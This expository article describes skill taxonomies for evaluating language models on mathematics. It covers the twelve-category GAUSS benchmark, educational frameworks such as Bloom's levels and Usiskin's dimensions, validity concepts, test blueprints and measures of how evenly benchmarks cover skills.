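# Mathematical skill taxonomies for evaluating language models: abstract structures, transfer between areas and learning from reading

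## Why mathematical problems are sorted by skill

A mathematical skill taxonomy is a list of abilities, such as calculating accurately, writing a proof or reasoning about an abstract structure. Test designers use it to classify problems by what the solver has to do. Examiners have used such lists since the 1950s. Researchers now apply them to large language models because the best models score close to full marks on many older mathematics tests, and an overall mark no longer shows where they are weak. For example, *GAUSS* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2025) sorts problems into twelve skills to give each model a profile of strengths and weaknesses.

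### What an accuracy figure leaves out

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems, called items, with a scoring rule, and researchers use it to compare models. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models. It describes a benchmark as a task and a metric that together stand for something nobody can observe directly, which psychologists call a construct. Its example is GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. The construct is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to give short answers to the word problems, and the metric is exact match, so an answer earns credit only if it agrees with the stored one.

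Evaluations usually report accuracy, the share of items a model gets right. This average treats every item as equally good evidence of a single ability, an assumption that *SkillEval* (2026) calls typically implausible. Zhang and colleagues give the example of an algebra problem that requires a known theorem, symbolic computation, a written proof and intuition about what is plausible. A wrong answer lowers accuracy by the same amount whichever of these went wrong.

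Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment to separate the causes of failure in *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough*. They had a strong model break 354 problems into intermediate steps with known answers. Six other models then tried each problem with no help, with the list of steps, and with both the list and the answers to the steps. The models also tried every step separately, with eight attempts each time. Suppose a model can solve every step separately but fails the whole problem without help. If it succeeds once it has the list, it was missing a plan. If it also needs the answers, it had trouble carrying out the steps. If it still fails with both, it could not combine the steps into a solution.

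Two of the six models were versions of the same small model that had gone through different training, and they got almost the same share of unaided attempts right (10.7% and 10.6%). Given the list of steps and their answers, one solved a further 18.1% of problems and the other 19.5%, a difference of about five problems, which is too few to prove much. Two larger models differed more clearly, in ways that their unaided accuracy didn't show. DeepSeek-V3.1 got 28.4% of unaided attempts right and gpt-oss-20b 25.7%, but with help gpt-oss-20b reached a correct answer at least once on 60.5% of the problems and DeepSeek-V3.1 on only 51.7%. DeepSeek-V3.1 also had more problems on which it failed some step outright and never reached a correct answer even with help (13%, against 6–9% for gpt-oss-20b).

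For all six models, the most common failure was in combining steps, which accounted for 33–48% of problems, or 24–37% after Wang and colleagues removed suspected grading errors. Those shares hold only for this set, because they chose problems that one particular model could solve in parts but not as a whole. An ordinary test would contain fewer such problems.

Models can fail for different reasons even when the topic and method stay the same. In *LinAlg-Bench*, Agarwal, Rajbhar and Tariq J. (2026) had ten models do calculations on square matrices (grids of numbers) with three, four or five rows, without access to code, and labelled all 1,156 wrong answers by the earliest error. With three rows, sign errors made up 33.0% of the failures, and cases where the model gave up on the calculation or invented a result made up 17.0%. With five rows, the proportions were 17.2% and 47.1%. Agarwal and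 colleagues attribute the shift to a limit on working memory, which error counts can suggest but not confirm. A sign error and an invented result both score zero, although a developer would want to treat them differently.

### Topic, difficulty and skill

A model's overall score is commonly broken down by topic. The *SKYLENAGE Technical Report* (Alibaba Group, 2025) sorts 150 contest-style problems into seven subjects, from algebra to probability, and finds that different models led in different subjects. These results can help someone choose a model for combinatorics, but they do not explain why a model does badly in it. The model may miscount cases, be unable to write a proof by induction, or never have encountered the relevant theorem.

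Problems can also be sorted by difficulty, measured by educational stage or by the proportion of solvers who succeed. Benchmarks need hard problems to separate strong models. In Alibaba's comparison, eleven of the twelve models with a reported score on MATH-500, a selection of older competition problems, got more than 90%. But two problems can be equally hard for unrelated reasons. Gilbey and Robson (2017), in *A new taxonomy for rich formal mathematics assessments*, conclude from writing a British university admissions test that difficulty is independent of the kind of thinking a question requires. An awkward sum without a calculator is routine, but many candidates get it wrong, while some of their logic puzzles were unfamiliar and needed real thought but proved very easy. Examiners do confuse the two. Berger, Bowie and Nyaumwe (2010), in *Taxonomy matters*, criticise the official guidelines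 for South African school-leaving examinations for conflating cognitive level with type of mathematical activity.

Sorting problems by skill means sorting them by what the solver has to do. One GAUSS problem shows how this differs from sorting by topic or difficulty. The solver must find a set A of numbers between 0 and 1 such that every interval in that range, however short, has a part inside A and a part outside it, both of positive length. Its topic is measure theory, the branch of analysis that generalises the idea of length. Its difficulty is advanced undergraduate or early graduate level. Zhang and colleagues file it under the skill of transferring methods between areas, because they want a solution that uses probability.

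In one such solution, we write a number between 0 and 1 in binary and read its digits as coin tosses. Starting from zero, we add 1/n if the nth toss is heads and subtract 1/n if it is tails. With probability one the running total converges, and A is the set of numbers for which the limit is positive. Any interval contains a smaller one made up of the numbers that begin with a particular finite string of digits. The remaining tosses can still make the limit positive or negative, each with positive probability, so A and its complement both have positive length in every interval.

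The problem also has a well-known solution within measure theory, which builds A out of nested sets full of gaps. A solver who uses it doesn't transfer ideas between areas, so Zhang and colleagues added a hint to look for a probabilistic construction. Unlike a topic label, a skill label can't be determined from the problem alone, because it depends on how the examiner expects people to solve it, and this causes much of the trouble with skill taxonomies.

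### Taxonomies made for students

Sorting by skill began as a way to save examiners work. Krathwohl (2002), in *A Revision of Bloom's Taxonomy*, recalls that Benjamin Bloom, an examinations official at the University of Chicago, wanted universities to share test questions. A shared question bank is useful only if the contributors agree on what each question measures. From 1949, Bloom met with measurement specialists about twice a year to settle this, and in 1956 the group, which included Krathwohl, published six levels: knowledge, comprehension, application, analysis, synthesis and evaluation. They assumed that students had to master each level before the next. When educators sorted existing tests and course objectives by these levels, they almost always found a heavy emphasis on recall.

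A revision in 2001 relaxed the strict order and split the scheme in two. Krathwohl explains the split by noting that a learning objective has a noun for the subject matter and a verb for what the student does with it. "State Lagrange's theorem" and "prove Lagrange's theorem" share a noun, and so would share a topic, but they require the student to do different things.

Bloom's levels were meant for every school subject. In 1996 Smith and colleagues adapted them to university mathematics as the MATH taxonomy, short for Mathematical Assessment Task Hierarchy (it has no connection with the MATH benchmark for language models). It has eight categories in three groups:

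- Group A covers recalling facts, comprehending them and using routine procedures.
- Group B covers transferring information from one form to another and applying knowledge in new situations.
- Group C covers justifying and interpreting, drawing implications or making conjectures, and evaluating.

Smith and colleagues wanted their taxonomy to help lecturers set balanced exams. Thoma and Iannone (2015), in *Analysing university closed book examinations using two frameworks*, point out that it was not meant to give every question a unique label. They applied it to an abstract algebra exam, and the parts of a single question fell into five of the eight categories. Describing the 24 rotations of a cube counted as information transfer, because the student turns a mental picture into a list. Stating Lagrange's theorem, that the size of any subgroup of a finite group divides the size of the group,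 counted as factual knowledge, and proving it counted as justification.

The taxonomy has revealed differences that a syllabus would not show. Gilbey and Robson cite Darlington's finding that pure mathematics exam papers for British school-leavers consisted mostly of Group A questions, with some from Group B, whereas university exam papers had a large proportion from Group C. A student with excellent school marks might therefore have had little practice in the skills a mathematics degree requires.

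Zalman Usiskin, who developed school mathematics courses at Chicago, divides the understanding of a concept into five dimensions and rejects the idea of levels. *What Does It Mean to Understand Some Mathematics?* (Usiskin, 2012) works through the dimensions for the multiplication of fractions. For 2/3 × 4/5, a student with skill-algorithm understanding gets 8/15 and knows which shortcut suits which numbers. One with property-proof understanding can derive the rule from the basic laws of arithmetic. Use-application understanding means knowing when to multiply, for instance to find the area of a field 2/3 km by 4/5 km. A student with representation-metaphor understanding can draw a square cut into 15 rectangles with 8 of them shaded twice. History-culture understanding concerns where fractions and their notation came from.

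Students can acquire these dimensions in any order. Usiskin taught algebra through real-world applications in the 1970s and found that students often knew how to apply it before they could do the paper-and-pencil work. Bloom, who was in the same department, wanted to call such application higher-order thinking. Usiskin replied that daily practice could turn a higher-order task into a lower-order one. He and his colleagues sorted the test items in their textbooks by four of the dimensions, leaving out history.

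Usiskin also objected to single scales, and his objection applies equally well to accuracy. Test makers often discard items that strong students miss unexpectedly often, assuming the items are flawed. Usiskin suggests that such items may belong to another dimension. Long, Dunne and de Kock (2014), in *Mathematics, curriculum and assessment*, found Bloom's categories too general for reporting results to South African teachers, so they used a grid with Usiskin's dimensions along one side and a version of Bloom's levels along the other.

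All these schemes depend on knowing what the student has already learned. Gilbey and Robson observe that factorising a cubic when one root is given takes considerable creative thought at 16 and should be routine two years later, so they fix a syllabus and a narrow age range. Nobody can fix a syllabus for a language model. Its training text may include thousands of near-copies of an item or none, so the same item may test invention in one model and memory in another. Outsiders usually cannot check the training text to find out which.

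Huber and Niklaus (2025), in *LLMs meet Bloom's Taxonomy*, nevertheless applied Bloom's levels to the most widely used language-model benchmarks. They found that models generally do better at the lower levels and that the benchmarks have significant gaps in the skills they cover. *Beyond Scores* (2026) divides skills much more finely. It scores 41 models on each of 35 abilities, using a Q-matrix, a table that records which abilities each item requires.

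### Skills for unfamiliar mathematics

Someone starting a new mathematical problem often has no worked example to imitate. The definitions may be in a paper published last month, so the solver has to learn them by reading. The objects may be unlike anything in a textbook, so the solver has to reason from the rules that define them, as an algebraist does with a group whose elements could be numbers, rotations or card shuffles. When the standard methods of the area fail, a method from another area may work, as coin tosses did for the set A.

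Learning from reading, reasoning about abstract structures and transferring methods are the skills most directly relevant to whether a model can do unfamiliar mathematics. Recall and calculation also matter for research, but a model can do well on tests of them when the problems resemble those in its training text. High scores on tests of reading, abstraction and transfer would be better evidence that a model can do unfamiliar mathematics, provided the problems require those skills.

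### When a score measures what its name promises

Construct validity is the degree to which a score reflects the construct it is named after. If a model can solve every item in a "transfer" section with standard methods from the item's own area, the section has low construct validity, however hard the items are. Bean and colleagues found that 53.4% of the articles they reviewed offered some evidence of construct validity, but they counted generously, including cases where the designers merely suggested that their tasks came closer to what users want. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. These methods matter a good deal for skill scores because dividing a benchmark into skills leaves fewer items for each score.

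A test has content validity if its items cover all the important parts of the construct it measures. A test of abstract algebra with fifty questions on groups and none on rings or fields lacks content validity. Bean and colleagues give a subtler example, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a school competition whose problems often serve as a benchmark. Candidates may not use calculators, so the setters choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A model's AIME score is therefore a poor guide to how well it handles larger numbers.

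Discriminant validity requires tests of supposedly different abilities to give different results. If twenty models rank in the same order, with the same gaps between their scores, on both writing proofs and manipulating symbols, the two labels may well name one ability. A skill profile of twelve numbers would then contain much less information than it appears to.

Criterion validity is how well a test's results agree with an outside measure of the same ability. A mathematics admissions test has it if candidates with high marks go on to do well in their degrees, and Gilbey and Robson report very strong results of this kind from their early trials. Language models don't take degrees, so researchers need another outside measure, such as a model's record on research problems.

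## The GAUSS taxonomy of twelve mathematical skills

GAUSS (General Assessment of Underlying Structured Skills in Mathematics) appeared in September 2025. Its two lead authors, Yue Zhang and Jiaxin Zhang, worked at Hyperbolic Labs, a company that rents out computing power for AI, and most of their six colleagues worked at universities in California. GAUSS describes three problems with existing benchmarks. The first, which it calls low skill resolution, is that accuracy doesn't show why a model failed. The second is saturation, which occurs when the best models score so high that a benchmark no longer separates them. The third is contamination, which occurs when test items or their answers appear in a model's training data.

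To deal with these problems, Zhang and colleagues labelled items by skill, took most of them from advanced university courses and elite competitions, and looked for sources unlikely to be in models' training data. They acknowledge that FrontierMath, a 2024 benchmark with problems up to research level, had already partly fixed saturation and contamination. FrontierMath had no skill labels, so the labels are GAUSS's main addition.

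The published items are weakly protected against contamination. They include a problem from the 1977 International Mathematical Olympiad and two faulty proofs from MathOverflow and Mathematics Stack Exchange, where they had been discussed since 2010 and 2013.

### Categories and sub-skills

The taxonomy has three domains, twelve categories and 26 sub-skills. The table lists them with the scores of GPT-5-thinking, the OpenAI model that Zhang and colleagues tested. A category's score is the average of its sub-skill scores.

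| Domain | Category | Sub-skills, with GPT-5-thinking's score on each (%) | Category score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and understanding | Memory of mathematical knowledge | Taxonomy of subjects (100); key mathematical statements (0) | 50 |
| | Understanding of theories | Understanding theorems (0); applying classical results (0) | 0 |
| | Computational and analytical skills | Computational fluency (0); symbolic manipulation (0) | 0 |
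| Problem solving and communication | Problem-solving framework | Interpreting and analysing problems (50); applying strategies (0) | 25 |
| | Logical thinking and reasoning | Constructing proofs (0); evaluating existing arguments (100) | 50 |
| | Writing and presentation | Writing structured proofs (100); communicating to different audiences (0) | 50 |
| Learning, meta skills and creativity | Learning new knowledge | Reading and understanding advanced materials (100); self-directed learning (0) | 50 |
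| | Intuition | Geometric intuition (0); plausibility checks (100); numerical or asymptotic estimation (0); aesthetic judgement (100) | 50 |
| | Meta skills | Thinking abstractly (33); transferring methods across domains (100) | 67 |
| | Mathematical modelling | Translating real-world problems into mathematics (0) | 0 |
| | Generalisation | Identifying patterns from examples (0); developing unifying theories (33) | 17 |
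| | Creativity | Posing new problems (100); inventing methods (100); lateral thinking (0) | 67 |

Abstraction, transfer and learning from reading all belong to the third domain. Zhang and colleagues class "thinking abstractly" and "transferring methods across domains" as meta skills, which they describe as going beyond any one type of problem.

GAUSS gives learning from reading its own category and divides it by what the reader does with the text. "Reading and understanding advanced materials" covers following the definitions, theorems and derivations in a textbook or research paper. "Self-directed learning" also requires the solver to learn an unfamiliar technique and use it to solve a problem or extend a known result.

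### How a category becomes a pass or a fail

Zhang and colleagues give each sub-skill a definition and a "design principle", which is an instruction to whoever chooses or writes the problems. For example, the category of logical thinking and reasoning includes the sub-skill of evaluating existing arguments, which they define as checking that a proof is valid, complete and free of unjustified assumptions. The design principle is to use arguments that "appear plausible but contain subtle errors, missing steps, or unjustified claims".

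One of the resulting items asks the model to check a proof that any two Banach norms on the same vector space are equivalent, a claim that is false for infinite-dimensional spaces. A norm gives every vector in a space a length. It is a Banach norm if every sequence whose terms get arbitrarily close to one another has a limit in the space. Two norms are equivalent if each is at most a fixed multiple of the other.

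The faulty proof adds the two norms to make a third. The terms of a sequence get close together under the third norm exactly when they do so under both original norms. The mistake is to infer from this that the third norm is also a Banach norm, which would give the equivalence by a standard result called the open mapping theorem. A sequence whose terms get close together under both original norms has a limit under each, but these limits may be different vectors, in which case the sequence has no limit under the third norm.

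GPT-5-thinking found this gap. It also constructed two Banach norms that aren't equivalent, which the item did not ask for. The rubric had one point, for finding the gap, so the model scored 1 out of 1 and passed. On other items, partial credit did not count toward the profile, so an answer that earned two of three points was still recorded as a failure.

This design principle is narrower than the definition. A good proof checker accepts sound proofs and rejects faulty ones, but the principle calls only for faulty proofs, and both published items contain an error. A model can't pass by objecting to everything, because the rubric requires the right objection. But a score of 100% doesn't measure how often the model would reject a correct proof.

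The gap is wider in the memory category. Zhang and colleagues illustrate "key mathematical statements" with the Intermediate Value Theorem and Fermat's Little Theorem, which every mathematics student learns. Yet their design principle is to test statements that experts know but standard textbooks usually omit. A model could therefore score zero even if it remembered everything from an undergraduate course.

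The principles also differ in how strictly a problem must depend on the skill it tests. For problem-solving strategies such as induction, the most effective solution must use the intended strategy. A transfer problem only has to be one that "can be approached using techniques from other mathematical domains", so ordinary methods may work too, as they do for the set A. The principle for self-directed learning calls for a short excerpt from an advanced text and a technical question, but the sample item as printed only names a paper and a concept.

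GAUSS uses the same olympiad problem in its creativity and intuition categories. The problem is to find the greatest possible length of a sequence of numbers in which every seven consecutive terms have a negative sum and every eleven consecutive terms have a positive sum. In the creativity item, the model must give at least two solutions, which tests its ability to invent methods. In the intuition item, the model is given two solutions and must judge which is more elegant.

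The neater solution uses s(n) for the sum of the first n terms, so that s(n+7) is always less than s(n) and s(n+11) is always greater. With 17 terms, these inequalities form a chain that begins and ends with zero, which would make zero less than itself. The longest possible sequence therefore has 16 terms. GPT-5-thinking passed the creativity item, but the problem was nearly fifty years old, so its score of 100% for inventing methods may reflect knowledge of existing solutions.

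### The published profile of GPT-5-thinking

GPT-5-thinking, which newer models have long since replaced, got full marks on nine sub-skills and zero on fourteen. Zhang and colleagues conclude that it was good at organising knowledge, finding errors, reading technical material and posing problems, but had persistent difficulty with applying theorems, symbolic computation and problem-solving strategies. These are strong conclusions for a test with one to four problems per sub-skill, and the model's answers raise further doubts about them.

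The 0% score for computational fluency comes from a single problem, the integral of log(1 + x^(2+√3))/(1 + x) from 0 to 1. This integral is difficult, as the design principle required, so failing it is poor evidence that a model makes errors in ordinary calculations.

Another failure concerns the skill of applying strategies. In the problem, five numbers, each at least −1, add up to 5 and are arranged in a circle. The solver has to find the smallest and largest possible products of the five sums of neighbouring numbers. The intended strategy is to break the problem into cases. GPT-5-thinking did this for the smallest product, using the number of negative sums to define the cases, and correctly got −512. For the largest, it assumed that any negative sum would make the product negative or zero, and answered 32. But two negative sums can give a positive product, and the true maximum is 288.

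The model had used the intended strategy but failed to apply a rule about signs. The profile gives it a zero for this sub-skill, with the comment that strategy selection "is missing". On another item in the same group, about where to sit at a table to get the most cake, the model named the right seat but failed because its explanation had a gap.

Some of the scores depend on the same topic. Schramm–Loewner evolution, a theory of random curves in the plane, is the subject of both items on key statements, the only item on understanding theorems and all three items on learning new knowledge. A model that knows little about these curves may therefore appear to have poor memory and a poor understanding of theorems. Jiaxin Zhang proposed several of these items, and a 2025 research paper by Zhang supplies reference answers.

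In the published answers, for example, GPT-5-thinking used the same false formula on two items that it failed, which test the supposedly different skills of memory and understanding theorems. The memory item is about several random curves that grow at once. Mathematicians describe the growth of each curve with an operator, and the task is to state how these operators are related. GPT-5-thinking wrote that they commute, meaning that the order in which one applies them makes no difference, but the reference answer has an extra term that depends on the distance between the curves' starting points.

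Zhang and colleagues also compared GPT-5-thinking with o4-mini-high, an earlier OpenAI model. They found that GPT-5-thinking did better in the taxonomy of subjects, evaluating arguments, plausibility checks, writing proofs and reading advanced material, but differed little in most other categories. They advise caution about this comparison because they had not fully evaluated o4-mini-high.

Zhang and colleagues leave out this caution in the summary they published on Hyperbolic's website. They report "clear gains" and call GPT-5-thinking reliable for sorting problems by mathematical area, but neither of the two items behind that claim involves sorting problems. In one, the model has to give three versions of Floer homology, a tool for studying the shapes of spaces, with an application of each. In the other, it has to give the main subfields of a theory of random surfaces.

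The GAUSS developers planned to add problems from volunteers to the benchmark, automate the grading and publish profiles of many models. The project's GitHub page, GAUSS Math, lists only one public repository, which is for the main page and blog. It lists none for an enlarged problem set or later profiles.

### Where the categories overlap

Zhang and colleagues expect some problems to need several skills, and divide the weight of each such problem among those skills. This works when a problem combines distinct skills, but it doesn't help when two categories describe the same skill.

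Analogy appears in three places. It is one of the seven problem-solving strategies, where it means relating a problem to one the solver already knows how to solve. It also appears in the design principle for transfer, which refers to analogies between seemingly unrelated fields, and in the definition of lateral thinking. The strategy and transfer seem to differ in how far apart the two problems are, which depends on where one draws the borders between areas. GAUSS's example of transfer is the use of probability in combinatorics, but many combinatorics students now learn this as a standard technique, so for them it would be an ordinary strategy.

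Generalisation and abstract thinking are even harder to separate, and GAUSS describes GPT-5-thinking's result in each in terms of the other. The profile sums up its result for abstract thinking as a "partial ability to generalize beyond instances", while the website summary attributes its low score for generalisation to a limited ability to abstract. The two skills could be distinguished by where the solver starts. Deriving consequences from given axioms starts with the general rule and needs abstraction, while proposing a rule for several cases starts with the cases and needs generalisation. GAUSS's definitions roughly fit this distinction, but its items don't always follow it, and the one for self-directed learning requires the model to generalise a concept.

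The distinction between memory and understanding is also unclear. The definition of "understanding theorems" begins with accurate recall of their assumptions and conclusions, which is hard to distinguish from the memory skill of stating a theorem correctly.

### What justifies twelve

Zhang and colleagues present the twelve categories without deriving them from anything. They say they ground their evaluation in "human-like skill taxonomies", but they cite no work on educational taxonomies, such as Bloom's levels, the MATH taxonomy or Usiskin's dimensions. They also don't report a survey of mathematicians or a statistical analysis of test results. The list is a plausible account of what mathematicians do, written by people who know the subject, but another group could reasonably have chosen nine or fifteen categories.

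A later benchmark has a better-documented origin. In *From Atomic to Agentic*, Kuang, Li and colleagues (2026) collected definitions of mathematical abilities from the literature, compared them with existing data, and merged some and split others. They then dropped rarely studied abilities and consulted several mathematics experts. This left ten abilities on three levels. The lowest level includes recognising symbols and calculating, and the highest consists of applying theorems, self-reflection and learning new knowledge.

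This procedure is easier to defend, but leaving out rarely studied abilities biases the list towards what existing benchmarks cover. Transfer and creativity have no entries of their own. Learning new knowledge has one, but Kuang and colleagues did not test it because it is closely related to memory and difficult to evaluate in a single test.

### Two lists from psychology

Other researchers have based their lists on what psychologists know about human thinking in general. Both lists below are meant to measure progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), broadly a system with the full range of human mental abilities, so mathematics is only a small part of each.

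At Google DeepMind, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, named ten cognitive faculties. Eight are basic:

- perception
- generation, which means producing outputs such as text or actions
- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition, or knowing and monitoring one's own thinking
- executive functions, such as planning

The other two, problem solving and social cognition, are composite and draw on several of the basic ones.

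Mathematics appears in both groups. "Mathematical reasoning", under reasoning, covers calculations, including basic arithmetic and algebra. "Mathematical problem solving", under the composite faculty, covers using mathematical concepts and techniques to solve problems. This list has an advantage over GAUSS because it explicitly classifies problem solving as a mixture, so an evaluator who sees a low score there knows to look for a cause in the basic faculties.

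The learning faculty has six parts, including forming concepts, learning by watching others and learning a language, but none is the study of a written theory. A model that learned group theory from a chapter would use at least three faculties, with perception covering understanding the text, learning covering abstracting concepts from examples, and reasoning covering drawing conclusions. Transfer between areas has a closer counterpart in analogical reasoning, which uses knowledge of one situation to draw conclusions about a similar one.

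Burnell and colleagues decided against making creativity a faculty because it is hard to isolate and to judge objectively. In GAUSS, creativity is a full category, and it is one of the two in which GPT-5-thinking scored highest.

GAUSS calls its list a starting point, and the profiles it shows are of hypothetical systems. To build profiles of real systems, it proposes giving the same tasks to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education and reporting what share of them each system beats. This would work for arithmetic, but very few people in such a sample could answer a GAUSS item on random curves, so any model that solved one would beat nearly everyone.

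The second list comes from *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), which defines AGI as an AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Its ten components are general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, long-term memory storage, long-term memory retrieval, visual processing, auditory processing and speed. Each counts for 10% of the total score. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%.

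These components come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence. The theory is based on a century of factor analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of tests on which people's scores rise and fall together. Psychologists take each group as a sign of a distinct ability. The list therefore has an empirical basis that GAUSS lacks, but the evidence comes from people and may not hold for language models.

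Settling on ten abilities still involved some choice. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), one version of the theory has sixteen broad abilities, and Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical or sensory ones. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects that the designers also decide what weights to use, how to adapt human tests to machines and how to combine scores. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves describe equal weights as one of many possible choices and recommend reporting the whole profile along with the total.

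Hendrycks and colleagues divide mathematics by topic, into arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability and calculus. The skills that GAUSS separates within mathematics would fall partly under on-the-spot reasoning, the ability to solve new problems without relying on learned routines. Hendrycks and colleagues note that advanced mathematical problems require both mathematics and on-the-spot reasoning, but they have no separate category for transfer between areas.

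GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics on this list, a month after GPT-5-thinking scored 0% on GAUSS for both computation and understanding theorems. The two tests used different settings of the model, but the bigger difference is the difficulty of the questions. One of Hendrycks and colleagues' examples is a word problem about pens, and another is a calculus exercise like those in school exams. A percentage for a skill is hard to interpret without knowing how difficult the problems were.

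The results for learning also conflict, but here the GAUSS score is higher. Hendrycks and colleagues treat learning as long-term memory storage, the ability to keep new information from recent experience, and test it with requests such as recalling what a user said the day before. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero on this test. In GAUSS, GPT-5-thinking scored 100% for reading advanced material.

These scores are compatible, because a model can use a text during one conversation and retain nothing for the next. Hendrycks and colleagues regard very long prompts as a workaround for missing storage, and argue that they fail on tasks that build up over days or weeks. Using a text within one conversation may be enough for a mathematician who wants a model to apply a new definition. A research project that lasts for months would also need storage, which GAUSS does not test.

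## Balancing a test across skills

Once test designers have a list of skills, they have to decide how many items to write for each. GAUSS has four items on applying strategies but one on self-directed learning. These numbers determine how precise each score is and can determine which of two models scores higher.

### Test blueprints

Examiners often plan a test in a table called a blueprint before anyone writes a question. Its rows are skills, its columns are topics, and each cell gives the number of questions that should test that skill on that topic. The revised Bloom's taxonomy suits this layout because it separates the subject matter from what the student does with it.

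A blueprint keeps differences between topics from looking like differences between skills. Suppose a model gets 80% of algebra items and 40% of probability items right, whatever skill they test. The table shows its expected scores on two tests with ten items per skill.

| Test | Skill | Algebra items | Probability items | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uneven | Abstraction | 8 | 2 | 72% |
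| Uneven | Learning from reading | 2 | 8 | 48% |
| Even | Abstraction | 5 | 5 | 60% |
| Even | Learning from reading | 5 | 5 | 60% |

On the uneven test, the model appears to be 24 points better at abstraction than at reading, although it is equally good at both. The published GAUSS items are even more uneven, since all three items on learning new knowledge are about random curves.

Zhang and colleagues plan to label every problem volunteers send them by skill and subject, and to look for gaps in the resulting "skill–subject matrix". Their five subjects are algebra, analysis, combinatorics, geometry and topology, and probability and statistics. Crossing these with the 26 sub-skills gives 130 cells, so forty items, each with one skill and one subject, would leave at least 90 empty. Even the twelve broader categories give 60 cells, and at least 20 would be empty.

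Labelling problems as they arrive records what volunteers chose to send, whereas a blueprint specifies in advance which problems are needed. A volunteer who already has a good olympiad problem will probably submit it before writing a new item on reading a research paper. The labels would show the gap, but somebody would still have to commission the missing items.

Transfer between areas doesn't fit a table with one column per topic. The problem about the set A is a measure theory question with a solution from probability, so it could reasonably go in either column. A blueprint for transfer needs a column for each ordered pair of different areas, the first for the problem and the second for the method. Five subjects give 20 such pairs.

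Some benchmarks have a plan for their mix of problems that doesn't cover skills. When Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) announced the FrontierMath benchmark in *FrontierMath*, they planned to add problems while keeping the existing mix of problem types, difficulty levels and mathematical domains. Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs FrontierMath, now divides the main benchmark into four tiers of difficulty, from undergraduate to research level. A stable mix makes it easier to compare results from successive versions. But a skill that was rare in the first version is likely to stay rare, and this would be hard to notice without skill labels.

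### What existing benchmarks cover

Most benchmarks were not built from a skill blueprint, so researchers have gone back and labelled their items to see which skills they cover. Huber and Niklaus's audit found a strong emphasis on the lower levels of Bloom's taxonomy and marked gaps in analysis, evaluation and creation. Zhang, Ying and colleagues (2025), in *From Remembering to Metacognition*, came to a similar conclusion about 23 benchmarks. (They are a different group from the GAUSS team.)

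They had a language model give each item one of six cognitive levels, from remembering to creating, and one of four types of knowledge: factual, conceptual, procedural or metacognitive. That makes 24 possible combinations. They then measured how evenly each benchmark's items were spread, using four indices. One is the Shannon–Wiener index. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of items in each combination, and N is the number of combinations, the index is

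−(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …) / ln N.

It equals 1 when the items are spread evenly and 0 when they are all in one combination. Another measure is Simpson's index, 1 − (p₁² + p₂² + …), the chance that two randomly drawn items belong to different combinations. The table gives both measures for five mathematics benchmarks. Omni-MATH contains olympiad-level problems, and PutnamBench contains problems from the Putnam, a North American university competition.

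| Benchmark | Shannon–Wiener index | Simpson's index |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| MATH | 0.39 | 0.54 |
| AIME | 0.45 | 0.71 |
| Omni-MATH | 0.55 | 0.77 |
| PutnamBench | 0.61 | 0.82 |

GSM8K's items are about as concentrated as if they were split evenly between two of the 24 combinations, while PutnamBench's are as concentrated as if they were split evenly among seven.

Zhang, Ying and colleagues sorted the 23 benchmarks into five groups and found that mathematical reasoning was the least balanced on all four indices. This ranking depends largely on the grouping. They put Omni-MATH and PutnamBench under professional exams, the most balanced group. Moving both to mathematics raises that group's average Shannon–Wiener index from 0.355 to 0.430, close to the 0.447 for computer code.

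Their labels are also rougher than the reported agreement suggests. On a sample of 800 items, the model's labels matched those of human experts at least 90% of the time, but a label counted as a match if it was within one level of the experts' label. Under this rule, two people choosing among the six cognitive levels at random would agree 44% of the time. The model was also told not to solve the problems, although the skill an item tests depends on how people solve it.

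An even spread across skills is a doubtful goal. GSM8K was designed to test multi-step reasoning with simple arithmetic, so the similarity of most of its items isn't a flaw. A mathematics test doesn't need as many items on remembering facts as on creating proofs. The indices can show that a benchmark is narrow, but judging whether it is too narrow requires comparing its items with the blueprint its designers would have drawn up for their purpose, which is a question of content validity.

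*Beyond Scores* gives a more detailed count, using 35 abilities. A language model assigned these to items under expert supervision. The items come from MATH-500 and from the mathematics questions in two multiple-choice tests, MMLU and the harder MMLU-Pro. MATH-500 items were assigned about three abilities each on average. The table shows how many items were assigned each of seven abilities.

| Ability | MMLU (748 items) | MMLU-Pro (1,351 items) | MATH-500 (500 items) |
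|---|---|---|---|
| Synthesis and evaluation | 442 | 838 | 330 |
| Operations of numbers | 340 | 300 | 125 |
| Integral calculus | 16 | 113 | 0 |
| Statistical inference | 3 | 99 | 0 |
| Abstraction and generalisation | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Generation and construction | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Procedure execution | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Synthesis and evaluation (combining ideas and judging solutions) applies to 59–66% of the items, so a model's score for it will be close to its overall accuracy. Abstraction appears in only five of the 2,599 items. A model could get all five wrong and still score 99.8% on the three tests combined.

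The zeros for procedure execution can't be right, however. The skill is defined as carrying out algorithms or computational steps accurately, and hundreds of the same items are labelled as arithmetic operations. The labelling model probably used the arithmetic label where both applied. Some of the other small numbers may also reflect how the model chose between similar labels, so a count of five is best read as "very few".

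An audit can also miss a gap because the missing skill isn't on its list. None of the 35 abilities is learning from a text. The closest to transfer between areas is "concept manipulation", which means reorganising concepts for a new context and doesn't require a second area of mathematics. The list began with the abilities that a language model found in the items of the same three benchmarks, so it was unlikely to include a skill that none of them tests.

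### Two ways to average

When some skills have more items than others, there is more than one way to combine their scores. GAUSS uses three formulas:

- The sub-skill score is 100 × (items passed) / (items in the sub-skill).
- The balanced score of a category is the plain average of its sub-skill scores.
- The weighted score of a category is 100 × (items passed in the whole category) / (items in the whole category).

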